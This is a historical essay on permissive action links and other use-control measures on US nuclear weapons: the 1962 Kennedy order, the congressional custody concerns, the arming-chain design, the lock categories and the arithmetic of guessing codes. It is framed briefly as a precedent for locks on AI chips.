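# Permissive action links and other use-control devices on nuclear weapons as a precedent for locks on AI chips

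## What nuclear use control is and how a weapon is armed

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Someone who has the weapon but lacks the code should be unable to set it off. President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs onto American weapons in Europe in June 1962, in directive NSAM 160. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence involve building similar restrictions into the chips that train and run AI systems, and PALs provide more than sixty years of experience with such locks.

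*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device in or attached to a weapon system that blocks arming or launching until someone enters "a prescribed, discrete code or combination". A PAL can include cables and other equipment outside the weapon, so the term covers both the switch inside a warhead and the gear that a crew uses to send it a code.

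PALs are one type of use control, the set of measures that prevent deliberate unauthorized use of a weapon while allowing authorized use. Some of these measures lock the delivery system rather than the warhead. For example, crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers all need a code from outside before they can launch or release their weapons. Other measures disable a weapon on command or when someone tampers with it. Not all weapons have all of these features.

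### Safety, security and use control

Detonation safety is about accidents, such as a lightning strike, a shipboard fire or the crash of an aircraft carrying a bomb. Physical security is about possession, and the Department of Defense includes unauthorized access, sabotage, capture and theft under this heading. Use control is about what people can do with a weapon once they have it.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) gives the sharpest distinction between security and use control. Stevens spent three decades working to prevent nuclear weapon accidents, much of it at Sandia, which is responsible for much of the engineering around the nuclear core of American weapons. He defines physical security as the probability of losing possession of a weapon, and use control as the probability that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation once physical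 security has failed. By that definition, a coded lock is useful only after an adversary has got past the fences and guards and taken the weapon.

The Department of Defense's safety standards allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and a one-in-a-million chance in an accident. (A nuclear detonation here means any nuclear energy release greater than the explosion of four pounds of TNT.) Use control has no such numerical limits. Stevens explains that the risk depends on the threat, so designers work through scenarios instead of calculating a probability. Engineers can't estimate how clever a thief will be the way they can estimate how hot a fuel fire will burn. A weapon that meets the one-in-a-million standard for accidents may therefore still be easy for a knowledgeable person to misuse.

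The unlock code for a PAL and the unique signal for a safety switch look alike but serve different purposes. The code protects the weapon only as long as it stays secret. The signal is a pattern that a fire, crash or stray current is unlikely to produce. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) notes that the government does not even classify this pattern, and he calls the device that checks it "a safety system, not a security system".

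Official usage doesn't separate these terms as clearly. The Department of Energy's order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which took effect in August, groups safety, security and use control under the term "surety" and counts theft of a weapon as a form of "deliberate unauthorized use". The order sets a limited goal for use control, "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. It pairs the locks with programs to recover lost or stolen weapons, and a delay can give those programs time to work.

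### The always/never requirement

People in the nuclear weapons program refer to the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The Department of Energy calls a deliberate violation of the "never" half deliberate unauthorized use, and a deliberate violation of the "always" half denial of authorized use. The second term covers any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working, such as jamming a lock shut.

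Reliability and safety place conflicting demands on a weapon's wiring. In the 1940s the United States had enough fissile material for only a few bombs, and according to Stevens the designers at Los Alamos wanted fewer than one failure in fifty thousand uses. They achieved this by duplicating parts. For example, each detonator had two bridgewires connected in parallel, so that either one could fire it. Safety instead calls for switches in series, so that every switch must close before current can flow.

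Invented figures can illustrate how extra switches make a weapon less reliable. Suppose a switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing by accident, and the same chance of sticking open when the crew needs it. If two such switches are wired in series and their faults are independent, the chance that both close by accident falls to one in a million, while the chance that at least one sticks open rises to about two in a thousand. That is a good trade for a switch meant to prevent accidents. A coded lock can also fail when the hardware works perfectly, because the code may never reach the crew. This is most likely in a war that cuts communications, and duplicate wiring inside the weapon cannot prevent it.

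Weight and range also affect the tradeoff. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts a 1980s dispute over the W88, a warhead for the Trident submarine missile. Weapons designers and safety experts wanted an explosive that was harder to set off by accident, but it was heavier, which meant a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile. The Navy overruled them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman land-based missiles, told Burr that control of the most destructive American forces had for decades leaned "much more strongly toward always". His examples come from the strategic forces and are weaker evidence about the shorter-range weapons in Europe, where PALs began.

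### The arming chain

A typical modern weapon has a core of fissile material inside a shell of high explosive. Detonators set off the shell, the shell compresses the core, and the nuclear reaction follows. The detonators need a strong burst of electrical energy at the right moment, which they get from a unit called the firing set. Designers therefore have an obvious place to intervene. If they keep electrical energy away from the firing set and the detonators, the weapon cannot fire in the way its designers intended. (An accident that sets off the explosive directly is a separate problem, which designers address by shaping the weapon so that a detonation starting at one point gives almost no nuclear yield.)

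The arming chain is a row of open switches between a power source and the detonators. Stevens describes a bomb hanging in an aircraft with a series of components interrupting the electrical path. During and after release, the components become able to pass current one after another. Once all of them can, the weapon is armed and needs only the fuze, the device that triggers it at the chosen height or on impact.

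The coded switch is near the start of this row. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, explains that the codes for a PAL "enable prearming circuitry". Entering the right code closes one gap and makes the later steps possible, but it does not arm the weapon by itself.

An environmental sensing device (ESD) comes further along the path. It closes its part of the path only after it senses physical conditions that a warhead experiences in a real delivery but not on a storage rack, such as the acceleration of a launch.

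Strong links are closest to the detonators. Modern designs enclose the vital electrical parts in a barrier that keeps out stray energy. A strong link is a switch in that barrier, built to stay open during an accident so that current cannot pass. According to the Department of Defense, current safety requirements call for two independent strong links in each firing set. One responds to a unique signal that conveys human intent, which a person must enter because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The other responds to a unique signal for the correct flight path, which often comes from the trajectory sensors. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part the weapon needs in order to detonate. In a fire or crash, it fails before the strong links can.

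| Part of the chain | What closes it | Main purpose | Is the input secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded switch | The unlock code | Use control | Yes |
| Environmental sensing device | Physical conditions of delivery | Safety, with some use control | No code involved |
| Strong link for intent | A unique signal that a person enters | Safety | No |
| Strong link for trajectory | A unique signal that follows the expected flight | Safety, with some use control | No |

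The sequence for a bomb is roughly as follows. The crew enters the unlock code, which closes the coded switch, and then sends the intent signal, which closes the first strong link. After release, the sensors register the expected fall and the second strong link closes. Energy can then reach the firing set, and the fuze triggers detonation. The coded switch stops a thief who lacks the code, and even with the code, the second strong link stays open unless the sensors register the expected fall.

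This layout separates the parts by function, but the hardware may be less neatly divided. Bellovin suspects that a PAL works by controlling one of the strong links, which would make the coded switch and the safety gate parts of the same mechanism.

### Guards, pairs and shared custody

For the first decade, the main control was to keep the bomb's fissile core in a separate capsule, which a crew inserted only in preparation for a strike, in some designs after takeoff. Civilian agents of the Atomic Energy Commission held the capsules in a facility alongside the military's, so an officer who wanted to misuse a bomb first had to get the capsule from them. Stevens calls this control "absolute, not probabilistic" for everything except deliberate human action. The sealed-pit weapons of the mid-1950s ended it. They used fissile material more efficiently but left the factory with the core already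 inside the explosive. Weapons in storage were now complete, so control depended much more on the switches and on the people around the weapons.

Guards were and remain the most basic human control. The Department of Defense requires them to deny unauthorized people access to the weapons and, if that fails, to do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately.

The two-person rule guards against insiders by requiring at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Both need security clearance and must have passed a screening of their medical and personal records, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is a strong defense against one disturbed or disloyal person but a weaker one against two people working together. Blair told Burr that two members of a Minuteman crew could once have composed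 a complete and valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

Weapons in allied countries needed a further arrangement because the United States had placed nuclear warheads with forces it did not command. The ally owned the missile or aircraft, and an American unit on the same base kept custody of the warhead or bomb. Under the procedure described in the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, NATO commanders gave the allied unit its mission, and American commanders authorized the custodial unit to hand over the weapon. The custodial unit transferred it only after a valid order had arrived through both channels.

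The procedure worked as a control only while the weapon and the aircraft were apart, and forces on high alert kept them together. Burr relates that in late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, visited an air base where German fighter-bombers stood loaded with American nuclear weapons. He asked the young American soldier guarding them what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier was not sure. The American president had legal authority over the bombs and the sentry had custody, but the pilots had most of the practical ability to use them. A coded lock makes that ability depend on a number that the people beside the weapon do not have.

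### What is public and what is classified

The government publishes the purpose of use control but keeps most of how it works secret. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.8A* (2026) lists three special need-to-know categories for nuclear weapon data, and two of them, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, cover use control. According to the department's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), Sigma 14 covers how someone might misuse a weapon or stop it from working. Sigma 15 covers the design and function of the control systems, though some design information falls outside it. The government is more open about accident safety. The department's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) treats the use of features such as fire-resistant cores as largely unclassified.

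The histories have gaps for the same reason. Stevens wrote two versions of his, and the classified one has more detail and gives the outcomes of some disputes that the released one leaves unresolved. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, used libraries, Sandia's technical papers and documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, and concluded, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work". Official documents firmly support definitions, policies and many dates, but accounts of how a modern PAL works inside are mostly informed inference. Outsiders cannot check a claim that nobody could bypass one, because Sigma 14 exists to protect evidence about such weaknesses.

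## Why the United States put coded locks on its weapons in Europe

Nearly four years before Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons, Fred Iklé recommended them in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958). Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, also proposed making more use of environmental sensors. He later explained that deterrence can discourage a deliberate attack but "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman". He recalled that until 1957, one airman might have been alone with a weapon and able to set it off.

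In the same recollection, which the blog Isegoria reposted in *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé wrote that he had recommended two-person control and coded locks, and that General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force had every recommendation carried out. That cannot be true of the weapons in Europe, where the locks were still under development in late 1961. It may be partly true of the strategic bombers. In February 1961 Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official who had just spent six months studying the safety of strategic weapons, described a measure already in use at home. Bombers in the air received something along with their attack order, and without it some newer weapons would not function. (Censors have removed the words that describe it from the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*.)

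### Token custody

The pressure for locks in Europe came largely from Congress and grew out of a dispute about the law. In 1958 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses, supported amendments to the Atomic Energy Act that allowed closer nuclear cooperation with allies. James Ramey of the committee's staff wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that officials promised at the time that no complete weapon or nuclear component would leave the custody of American forces. The Defense Department also told the committee that the components would stay separate from the aircraft or missiles meant to carry them.

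The Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the United States supplied to allies, did not fit that description. Their American warheads were already mounted, and a launch required two keys, one held by an American officer. Ramey thought this gave the United States joint possession at most. He also complained that the committee had received no official word of the arrangement until it asked.

In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured fifteen weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Chet Holifield, a California congressman who became the committee's chairman, described their findings at a closed hearing two years later. He said the United States technically had custody of the weapons, but for practical purposes had handed them over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody" (*Executive Session*, 1962). He worried most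 about countries with unstable governments or strong Communist infiltration, where he saw a risk of espionage and sabotage. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes him as saying of the Jupiter missiles in February 1961 that the Italians had only to hit the American officer with a blackjack to get his key.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described an alert base in similar terms the same month. Two F-84F fighter-bombers with nuclear weapons attached stood ready to take off within five minutes. One American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. A fence surrounded the aircraft, with four guards outside it and a single American serviceman inside. Wiesner said the pilots clearly could leave with the weapons if they wanted to, and he believed that the arrangement broke the law.

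The uncertain young sentry Harold Agnew questioned was guarding a base like this. Burr recounts that Agnew, who was traveling with the committee, advised the soldier to disable the bombs by shooting at them. Agnew told this story on film decades later, so his exact words may be unreliable, but Wiesner's account from early 1961 supports its substance.

Agnew realized that a coded switch in a weapon's arming circuit, similar to one Sandia had already built for another purpose, could address the custody problem. Holifield recalled that Agnew proposed an electronic device whose master control would stay in American hands, to protect against seizure of the weapons or "a Colonel's Revolt". The group, which included a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, took the idea to the commission when it returned, and the weapons laboratories began work.

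The committee's report to the president set out six possible arrangements for the weapons, ranging from a return to full American possession to transferring them to individual NATO countries. Separating warheads from aircraft would have ended the quick alert. Transferring the weapons would have required a change in the law and created new nuclear powers. With a lock, the weapons could stay on alert while the United States regained some control over their use.

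### From the inspection to a crash program

Kennedy took up the issue within weeks of his inauguration. On February 23, 1961, he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he was reading Holifield's report and asked whether their control of nuclear weapons conformed to the law, according to the U.S. Navy's *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961).

Two days earlier, Wiesner and Stern had briefed Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, who was advising Kennedy on NATO. Stern was also worried about American forces. Military officers had told him that if an attack destroyed the top commanders, loyal aircraft commanders would know what to do without orders. Stern thought this was both dangerous and ineffective. Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska was about 40 miles from Strategic Air Command headquarters at Omaha. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident near Omaha, a bomber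 commander at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that war had begun. Stern said that such problems had led to an "interlock-permissive link" for American strategic forces, and that the same principles could apply in Europe.

At the briefing, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter suggested giving each host country its own code, so that nobody could use a weapon without both American and host consent. Others there thought it perfectly feasible to require signals from the United States, the host and NATO's supreme commander. Either arrangement would have given the host countries a veto over American weapons on their soil. The program that Wiesner later put to Kennedy did not include such a veto.

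Engineers first had to decide how much the lock should do. Stern compared mechanical and electronic interlocks in a paper that a State Department lawyer summarized in July 1961. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an OpEdNews repost of a National Security Archive briefing, summarizes the comparison. An electronic interlock could prevent both premature and unauthorized detonation but was years away. A mechanical one could stop unauthorized use and improve safety somewhat but would not prevent a premature detonation.

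The Berlin crisis of 1961 made control of the weapons in NATO Europe urgent, and in August Kennedy asked for measures to strengthen it while the crisis lasted. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to him that October, summarized the preliminary findings of a task force under General Earle Partridge. By then the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had ordered the development of a "permissive link", which the memorandum described as a combination lock. Custodians would receive the combination only when firing was authorized. The task force considered weapons for American forces adequately protected against seizure, but it wanted stronger custody of weapons intended for allied forces. It urged the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to give the link priority.

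The task force also feared that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use, because communications in NATO Europe were so vulnerable. General Lauris Norstad, then the supreme commander, wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from forward units, which might feel compelled to fire them to avoid losing them to the enemy. A lock could help prevent that kind of use, but unlocking the weapons would depend on the communications that the task force distrusted.

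### Wiesner's memorandum

On May 29, 1962, Wiesner sent Kennedy a review of how quickly the United States could equip its overseas weapons with locks and how much it would cost. It is attached to NSAM 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four objectives that a permissive link might serve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. protecting weapons against a mentally disturbed individual;
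2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. making weapons unusable if an organized group or a foreign power seized them by force.

Wiesner started with the best equipment available and asked what it could do, rather than designing the program around any one of these purposes. Existing measures gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and he thought the locks would make it "probably decisive". He was also confident that the locks would deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. He left the legal and political requirements out of his review. He acknowledged that the locks could not fully protect against forcible seizure until engineers had developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

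The locks only partly addressed the concerns of Holifield's committee, which had complained about the legality of American custody and feared that a foreign group would seize the weapons. Wiesner did not claim to have solved the legal problem, and he said openly that the equipment could not fully solve the seizure problem. He was most confident that it could stop a lone individual or a unit acting without orders. A lock would still have made a seized weapon harder to use, but how much harder would depend on how skilled its captors were and how much time they had.

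The Atomic Energy Commission recommended a mixture of equipment because it had to work with weapons already in service. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock opened by a preset numerical code. Some bombs could not easily take this device, so a mechanical combination lock would temporarily cover the socket for the arming plug, a part needed to arm the weapon. The plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles such as the Honest John and for eight-inch artillery shells would be kept in safes designed to destroy their contents.

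Wiesner had no device to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that was too small for the available devices and that troops might have to deploy far forward. A letter drafted for Kennedy the previous autumn had already singled it out because it was useful only in the hands of front-line forces. The program therefore left out a weapon especially exposed to the danger Norstad had described.

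Wiesner told Kennedy that three policy questions remained: whether to lock every weapon or only the most critical ones, such as high-yield weapons on quick alert; whether to include weapons for American forces; and whether to include weapons based in Britain. The commission had estimated the cost and completion date of five programs.

| Option | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost ($ millions) | Cost in fiscal 1963 ($ millions) |
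|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including those for British systems in Britain | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
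| 4 | All weapons for allied forces, and American weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on American systems in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| 5 | All of these, plus weapons on American systems in Britain and for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Locking every weapon meant for allied forces would have cost $10.2 million. Including the American forces would have added $13.2 million and eight months, so more than half of the largest program's money would have gone to weapons that no ally was supposed to operate. Wiesner considered even this a small cost and concluded that Kennedy could choose among the options entirely on policy grounds.

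Kennedy chose the largest program. NSAM 160, issued on June 6, committed the government to buy devices for all nuclear weapons that it had dispersed or would disperse to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He told McNamara to submit an installation schedule and to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of including both American and allied forces. Following another of Wiesner's recommendations, he ordered urgent research on more advanced links.

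The directive does not explain why Kennedy included American forces. One likely reason is diplomatic. Administration officials had been telling the Joint Committee that the United States needed a uniform nuclear policy within NATO. They had recently applied this principle to two-stage thermonuclear weapons, removing them from American alert aircraft when they decided not to place them on allied ones. Locking only the allied weapons would have implied to the allies that Washington trusted its own officers but not theirs. The other likely reason, which Stern had given, is that American officers might also act without orders.

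### Objections from the Joint Chiefs and the committee

The scope of the program troubled some of the people who had first asked for locks. On September 18, 1962, the Joint Committee discussed it with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was about to replace Norstad in Europe. Lemnitzer agreed that the links were useful in some areas, but he objected to the speed of the program and to its extension to American forces.

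He warned that a device rushed into service could in effect disarm the United States, because commanders might be unable to use their weapons when they needed them. He said that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that an explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, leaving American troops with weapons that did not work. The committee had evidence for this concern, having found that crews at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris. Lemnitzer replied that the military had put great effort into better communications, which would be working before the end of the year.

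Wiesner had addressed the same worries in his May memorandum. He wrote that the locks were simple and that people generally agreed they would not make the weapons less reliable. If a headquarters could send an order to fire, it should be able to send the combination too. If necessary, the government could release the combinations to the American custodians in the field, who would then be as ready to act as they had been without locks.

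The argument about sending the combination with the order is fairly strong, because a unit without an order would normally have no authority to fire, whether or not its weapons had locks. The lock would create a new problem mainly for commanders who already had permission to act on their own in an emergency. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower had approved instructions that allowed top commanders to use nuclear weapons if the president was missing or dead. To act on those instructions, a commander would need the combinations in advance.

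Releasing the combinations to the field is a weaker answer. It would restore readiness but remove much of the protection against unauthorized use when tension was highest, which is when Wiesner expected the locks to matter most. The choice between readiness and central control in a crisis therefore fell to whoever decided when to release the combinations.

Lemnitzer and the committee also agreed that weapons wholly in American hands did not need locks. Lemnitzer said foreigners had no opportunity to reach them. Holifield complained that the administration had gone further than the committee expected. He thought the locks might cause unnecessary obstruction or delay, particularly on American ships. He had wanted a selective measure against saboteurs and spies, and he rejected the argument for treating every NATO member alike. Congress had written the law so that it could judge each agreement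 with an ally on its merits. The committee also wanted operational experience with the locks before the government put them on every weapon system.

Much of this disagreement was about whom the locks were meant to stop. If they were meant to stop only foreign officers, locking a bomb on an American carrier added cost and delay for little benefit. The custodian's nationality mattered much less if the danger also included an American officer who misread an accident as an attack, or a unit about to lose its weapons to the enemy. Wiesner's list of objectives included "our own" forces alongside allied ones, and Kennedy's order followed this broader view.

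### Prescribed or permissive

At the September hearing Holifield called the device a "Prescribed Action Link" and, moments later, spoke of the "permissive link problem". Stevens's history of Sandia also has the heading "Advent of Prescribed Action Links (PAL)" for the early 1960s. "Permissive action link", which has the same abbreviation, later became the standard name.

The two names overlapped in use. Stern was already using "permissive link" in February 1961, and Kennedy used the term in his June 1962 order, three months before Holifield said "prescribed". "Prescribed" refers to the action that someone must take to operate the weapon, while "permissive" refers to the permission that the action represents. "Permissive" may have appealed more to officers who feared that a lock would keep them from using their weapons, but none of these documents explains the choice.

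### Wider dispersal and slow installation

Supporters of the locks later argued that they let the United States disperse its weapons more widely, because placing a weapon near an ally or a field unit was less risky if neither could use it without a code. The administration was already linking the locks to wider dispersal in the spring of 1962.

When Kennedy took office, he largely stopped sending warheads to Europe for allied forces while officials studied custody and control. About 500 were already there. In the spring of 1962 he approved roughly 1,000 more: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defense. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) summarizes the May 1 meeting at which officials explained the decision to the committee. One of Kennedy's conditions was that the Jupiters, and then other systems, receive permissive links as a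 top priority. But when Holifield asked about timing, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said the new warheads would go to Europe before the links were ready.

The initial expansion therefore relied on a promise of locks. Gilpatric also argued that the United States was obliged to provide the warheads because it had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles, and that Norstad wanted to be able to attack Soviet targets with his own forces. Senator Henry Jackson objected that sending nuclear weapons for allied strike aircraft amounted to proliferation. The planned links helped officials defend the policy. When a committee aide asked whether they would publicly explain American custody of weapons on alert aircraft, they replied that more detailed publicity should wait until the links had made that custody more effective.

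The records show that not all the locks were in place by September 1962, although some accounts say they were. At the hearing on September 18, Holifield described the $23.3 million for developing and producing the devices as money the administration had requested. Even the smallest of Wiesner's five options would not have been complete until June 1963. The September date might refer to the first installations. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had said in May that work on the Jupiters could begin that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following autumn. The United States soon removed the Jupiters from Europe as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis.

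In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the highest national priority. In August, officials put off a separate decision on locks for Minuteman missiles in the United States until they had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). In November, Kennedy (1963) was still asking for a summary of procedures for the permissive links.

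Installation probably continued past Wiesner's target of August 1964. The schedule attached to the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (July 22, 1964) listed requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966. Some of these may have been for newer weapons outside the original plan, so the schedule does not show when all the weapons that Kennedy had ordered locked in 1962 would have their locks.

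## How the coded switch works and how it changed

The switch that Harold Agnew proposed for the weapons in Europe began as a safety device. Stevens traces it to a routine briefing in 1960, at which Leon Smith and Don Cotter of Sandia told Agnew about new parts for weapon electrical systems. Sandia already had environmental sensing devices for missile warheads, but these could not protect an atomic demolition munition, a nuclear charge that soldiers place by hand. Such a weapon never flies, so its delivery has no distinctive conditions for a sensor to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could sit inside the weapon's case and respond to a signal instead of flight conditions. It closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from an outside source.

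Stevens describes the pulses as "a code but not in a cryptographic sense". Like the unique signals of later safety switches, they did not need to be secret. Agnew saw that if the pattern were secret, the same switch could stop a person who had the weapon from using it. A secret code has to be hard to guess, because a thief, unlike a stray current, can try one number after another. Its owner must also be able to replace it if it leaks.

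### From the controller to the arming circuit

Agnew set out the basic layout in a memorandum in January 1961. A decoder would sit somewhere hard to reach inside the weapon, and a cable would connect it to an easily reached socket. The decoder's output switch would hold open some of the circuits needed to arm the weapon until the right signal came through the cable. The owner could change that signal.

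To unlock an early version, two custodians connected a portable control box to the weapon by cable and turned its knobs to enter a four-digit code, of which each knew only half. The box sent the code to the switch as electrical signals. If the signals matched the switch's setting, the switch closed and completed its part of the arming circuit. Otherwise, it stayed open and the weapon could not arm in the normal way.

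Agnew's design interrupted the circuits that charge the firing set, rather than the wires from the firing set to the detonators. A lock on the wires would have needed a switch for each detonator, and some bombs of that period had dozens. The design also kept the firing set from charging while the weapon was locked, which made the weapon much safer.

Stevens explains that Sandia kept the coded switch separate from the safety switches because, although both normally stay open, they should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, whereas a coded switch should close as soon as practicable after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Sandia used separate hardware and separate groups of engineers for the two jobs. After a crew enters the code, the weapon has no coded protection until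 someone relocks it, but the safety switches still guard against an accident.

Air Force units with custody of missiles received the first conversion kits about seven months after the Atomic Energy Commission released the money. Crews had to operate this version, later named the Category A PAL, on the ground before they could commit a missile to its target. Sandia's engineers took a demonstration set weighing about 25 pounds to briefings in Washington as carry-on luggage. In the field, the batteries and chargers began to cause problems. Some in the military also deeply resented the equipment, which they felt civilians had forced on them. Two Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, worked with the units on both problems and sent the laboratory suggestions for design changes.

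### Combination locks and the lettered categories

The best public record of which weapons had which locks is a declassified government list. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection of papers on nuclear command, titles it "Categories of DOE designed PAL systems" and dates it to 1975. That date is probably too early, because the list refers to the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.

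The list covers mechanical combination locks and Categories A, B and D. Most public information about Categories C and F, and about limits on wrong code attempts, comes from secondary sources, including the Nuclear Weapon Archive's web page *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) and Bellovin's slides. Neither of these describes a Category E. A dagger marks entries that rest on secondary sources.

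| Type | Code length | Valid codes | Limit on wrong codes | Weapons | Added functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 5 digits | 1 | None listed | W45 and W54 demolition munitions; W33 and W48 artillery shells; W31 warhead for Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | None listed |
| Category A | 4 digits | 1 | None listed | W50 warhead for the Pershing missile | None listed |
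| Category B | 4 digits | 1 | Later versions only† | Some B28, B43, B53 and B61 bombs; W72 warhead for the Walleye glide bomb | Control from the cockpit |
| Category C | 6 digits† | 1† | Yes† | None listed | None listed |
| Category D | 6 digits | 6 | Yes† | B61-2 and B61-5 bombs; W70 warhead for the Lance missile; W79 and W82 artillery shells | Selective unlocking; codes for training and disablement† |
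| Category F | 12 digits† | Several† | Yes† | None listed | Permanent disablement after too many wrong codes† |

The mechanical locks were the simplest. According to the list, they prevented unauthorized use "in the intended mode", which is a narrow claim. Some of the locks in Wiesner's 1962 plan only covered the socket for an arming plug and were not part of the electrical circuit.

Category B made it possible to unlock a bomb from the cockpit, so an aircraft could take off with a locked bomb and receive the code in flight. Without that feature, the ground crew had to unlock the bomb before takeoff, which gave a pilot on alert a usable weapon even if no order to attack ever came. Not all aircraft had the equipment to unlock bombs in flight. According to Glenn's Museum, a private collector's website, the B61 bomb has a control panel on its side for setting its options before flight, and newer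 aircraft such as the B-2 can set the unlock code themselves.

Sandia originally designed Category D for the Lance, a short-range battlefield missile. Any of the switch's six codes would allow the weapon to arm, so commanders could release some weapons and leave others locked. For example, the missiles in one battalion might share one code, while every missile in the corps shared another. Headquarters could then unlock a single battalion or the whole corps by sending one code. Bellovin reports that PALs also respond to codes that do not unlock the weapon, including codes for testing it and for changing its unlock codes.

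The sources disagree about how many codes a crew had to enter. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes two different codes, entered at the same time or close together, as a form of two-person control. The government's declassified list gives Categories A and B a single four-digit code. Both may describe the same practice, in which two people each entered half of one number. If they conflict, the government's list is the better evidence.

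In the early 1960s, Sandia's engineers argued over whether the next generation of switches should be electromechanical or electronic. The declassified list describes its coded switches, including Category D, as electromechanical. Bellovin believes the newest PALs use a microprocessor, though they may still have mechanical parts.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A code with n decimal digits has 10^n possible values. Suppose the owner picks m working codes at random and a thief can try k different codes. Each try has an m/10^n chance of opening the lock, so the thief's chance of success is about mk/10^n. This is exact when only one code works, but slightly too high when several do, because it counts cases where more than one of the thief's codes would work more than once.

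A four-digit lock with one code and no limit on tries will open within 10,000 tries, and on average it will take about 5,000. If each try took ten seconds, a figure chosen for illustration, trying every number would take about 28 hours. Guards might well recover the weapon in that time, but without them the lock would not protect it for long. A dishonest custodian who already knew two of the four digits would have only 100 numbers to try, which would take less than 17 minutes. Splitting the code between two custodians kept either one from opening the lock at once, but the other custodian and the guards still had to prevent repeated guessing.

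A limited-try lockout makes a short code much harder to guess. If the lock allows three tries (also an invented figure), a thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a single four-digit code. With six valid six-digit codes, the chance is 18 in a million, or about 1 in 56,000. The six codes make a lucky guess six times as likely, but the two extra digits make it a hundred times less likely.

Longer codes are most useful if a thief finds a way around the limit. A machine that could make a thousand tries a second would need less than three minutes, on average, to find one of six valid six-digit codes. With six valid twelve-digit codes, it would need about four and a half years. (The number of valid codes in Category F may be different.)

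The limit on tries also protects less when many weapons share the same codes. A group that seized twenty such weapons could make three tries on each, or sixty in all. Its chance of finding a six-digit code would rise from 18 to 360 in a million, and the code would then open any of the weapons that still accepted codes. However, shared codes make it easier to release weapons quickly.

A lockout can also stop the weapon's owner. If a crew mistypes a code 2 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is eight in a million. But if headquarters has sent the wrong code, every try will fail however carefully the crew enters it. A saboteur could also deny authorized use by entering wrong numbers on purpose.

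How much damage this would do depends on what happens after the last allowed try. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, later Category B switches locked until someone reset them. Bellovin writes that recent PALs disable the weapon permanently. Permanent disabling protects better against a thief who has plenty of time, but the owner also loses the weapon.

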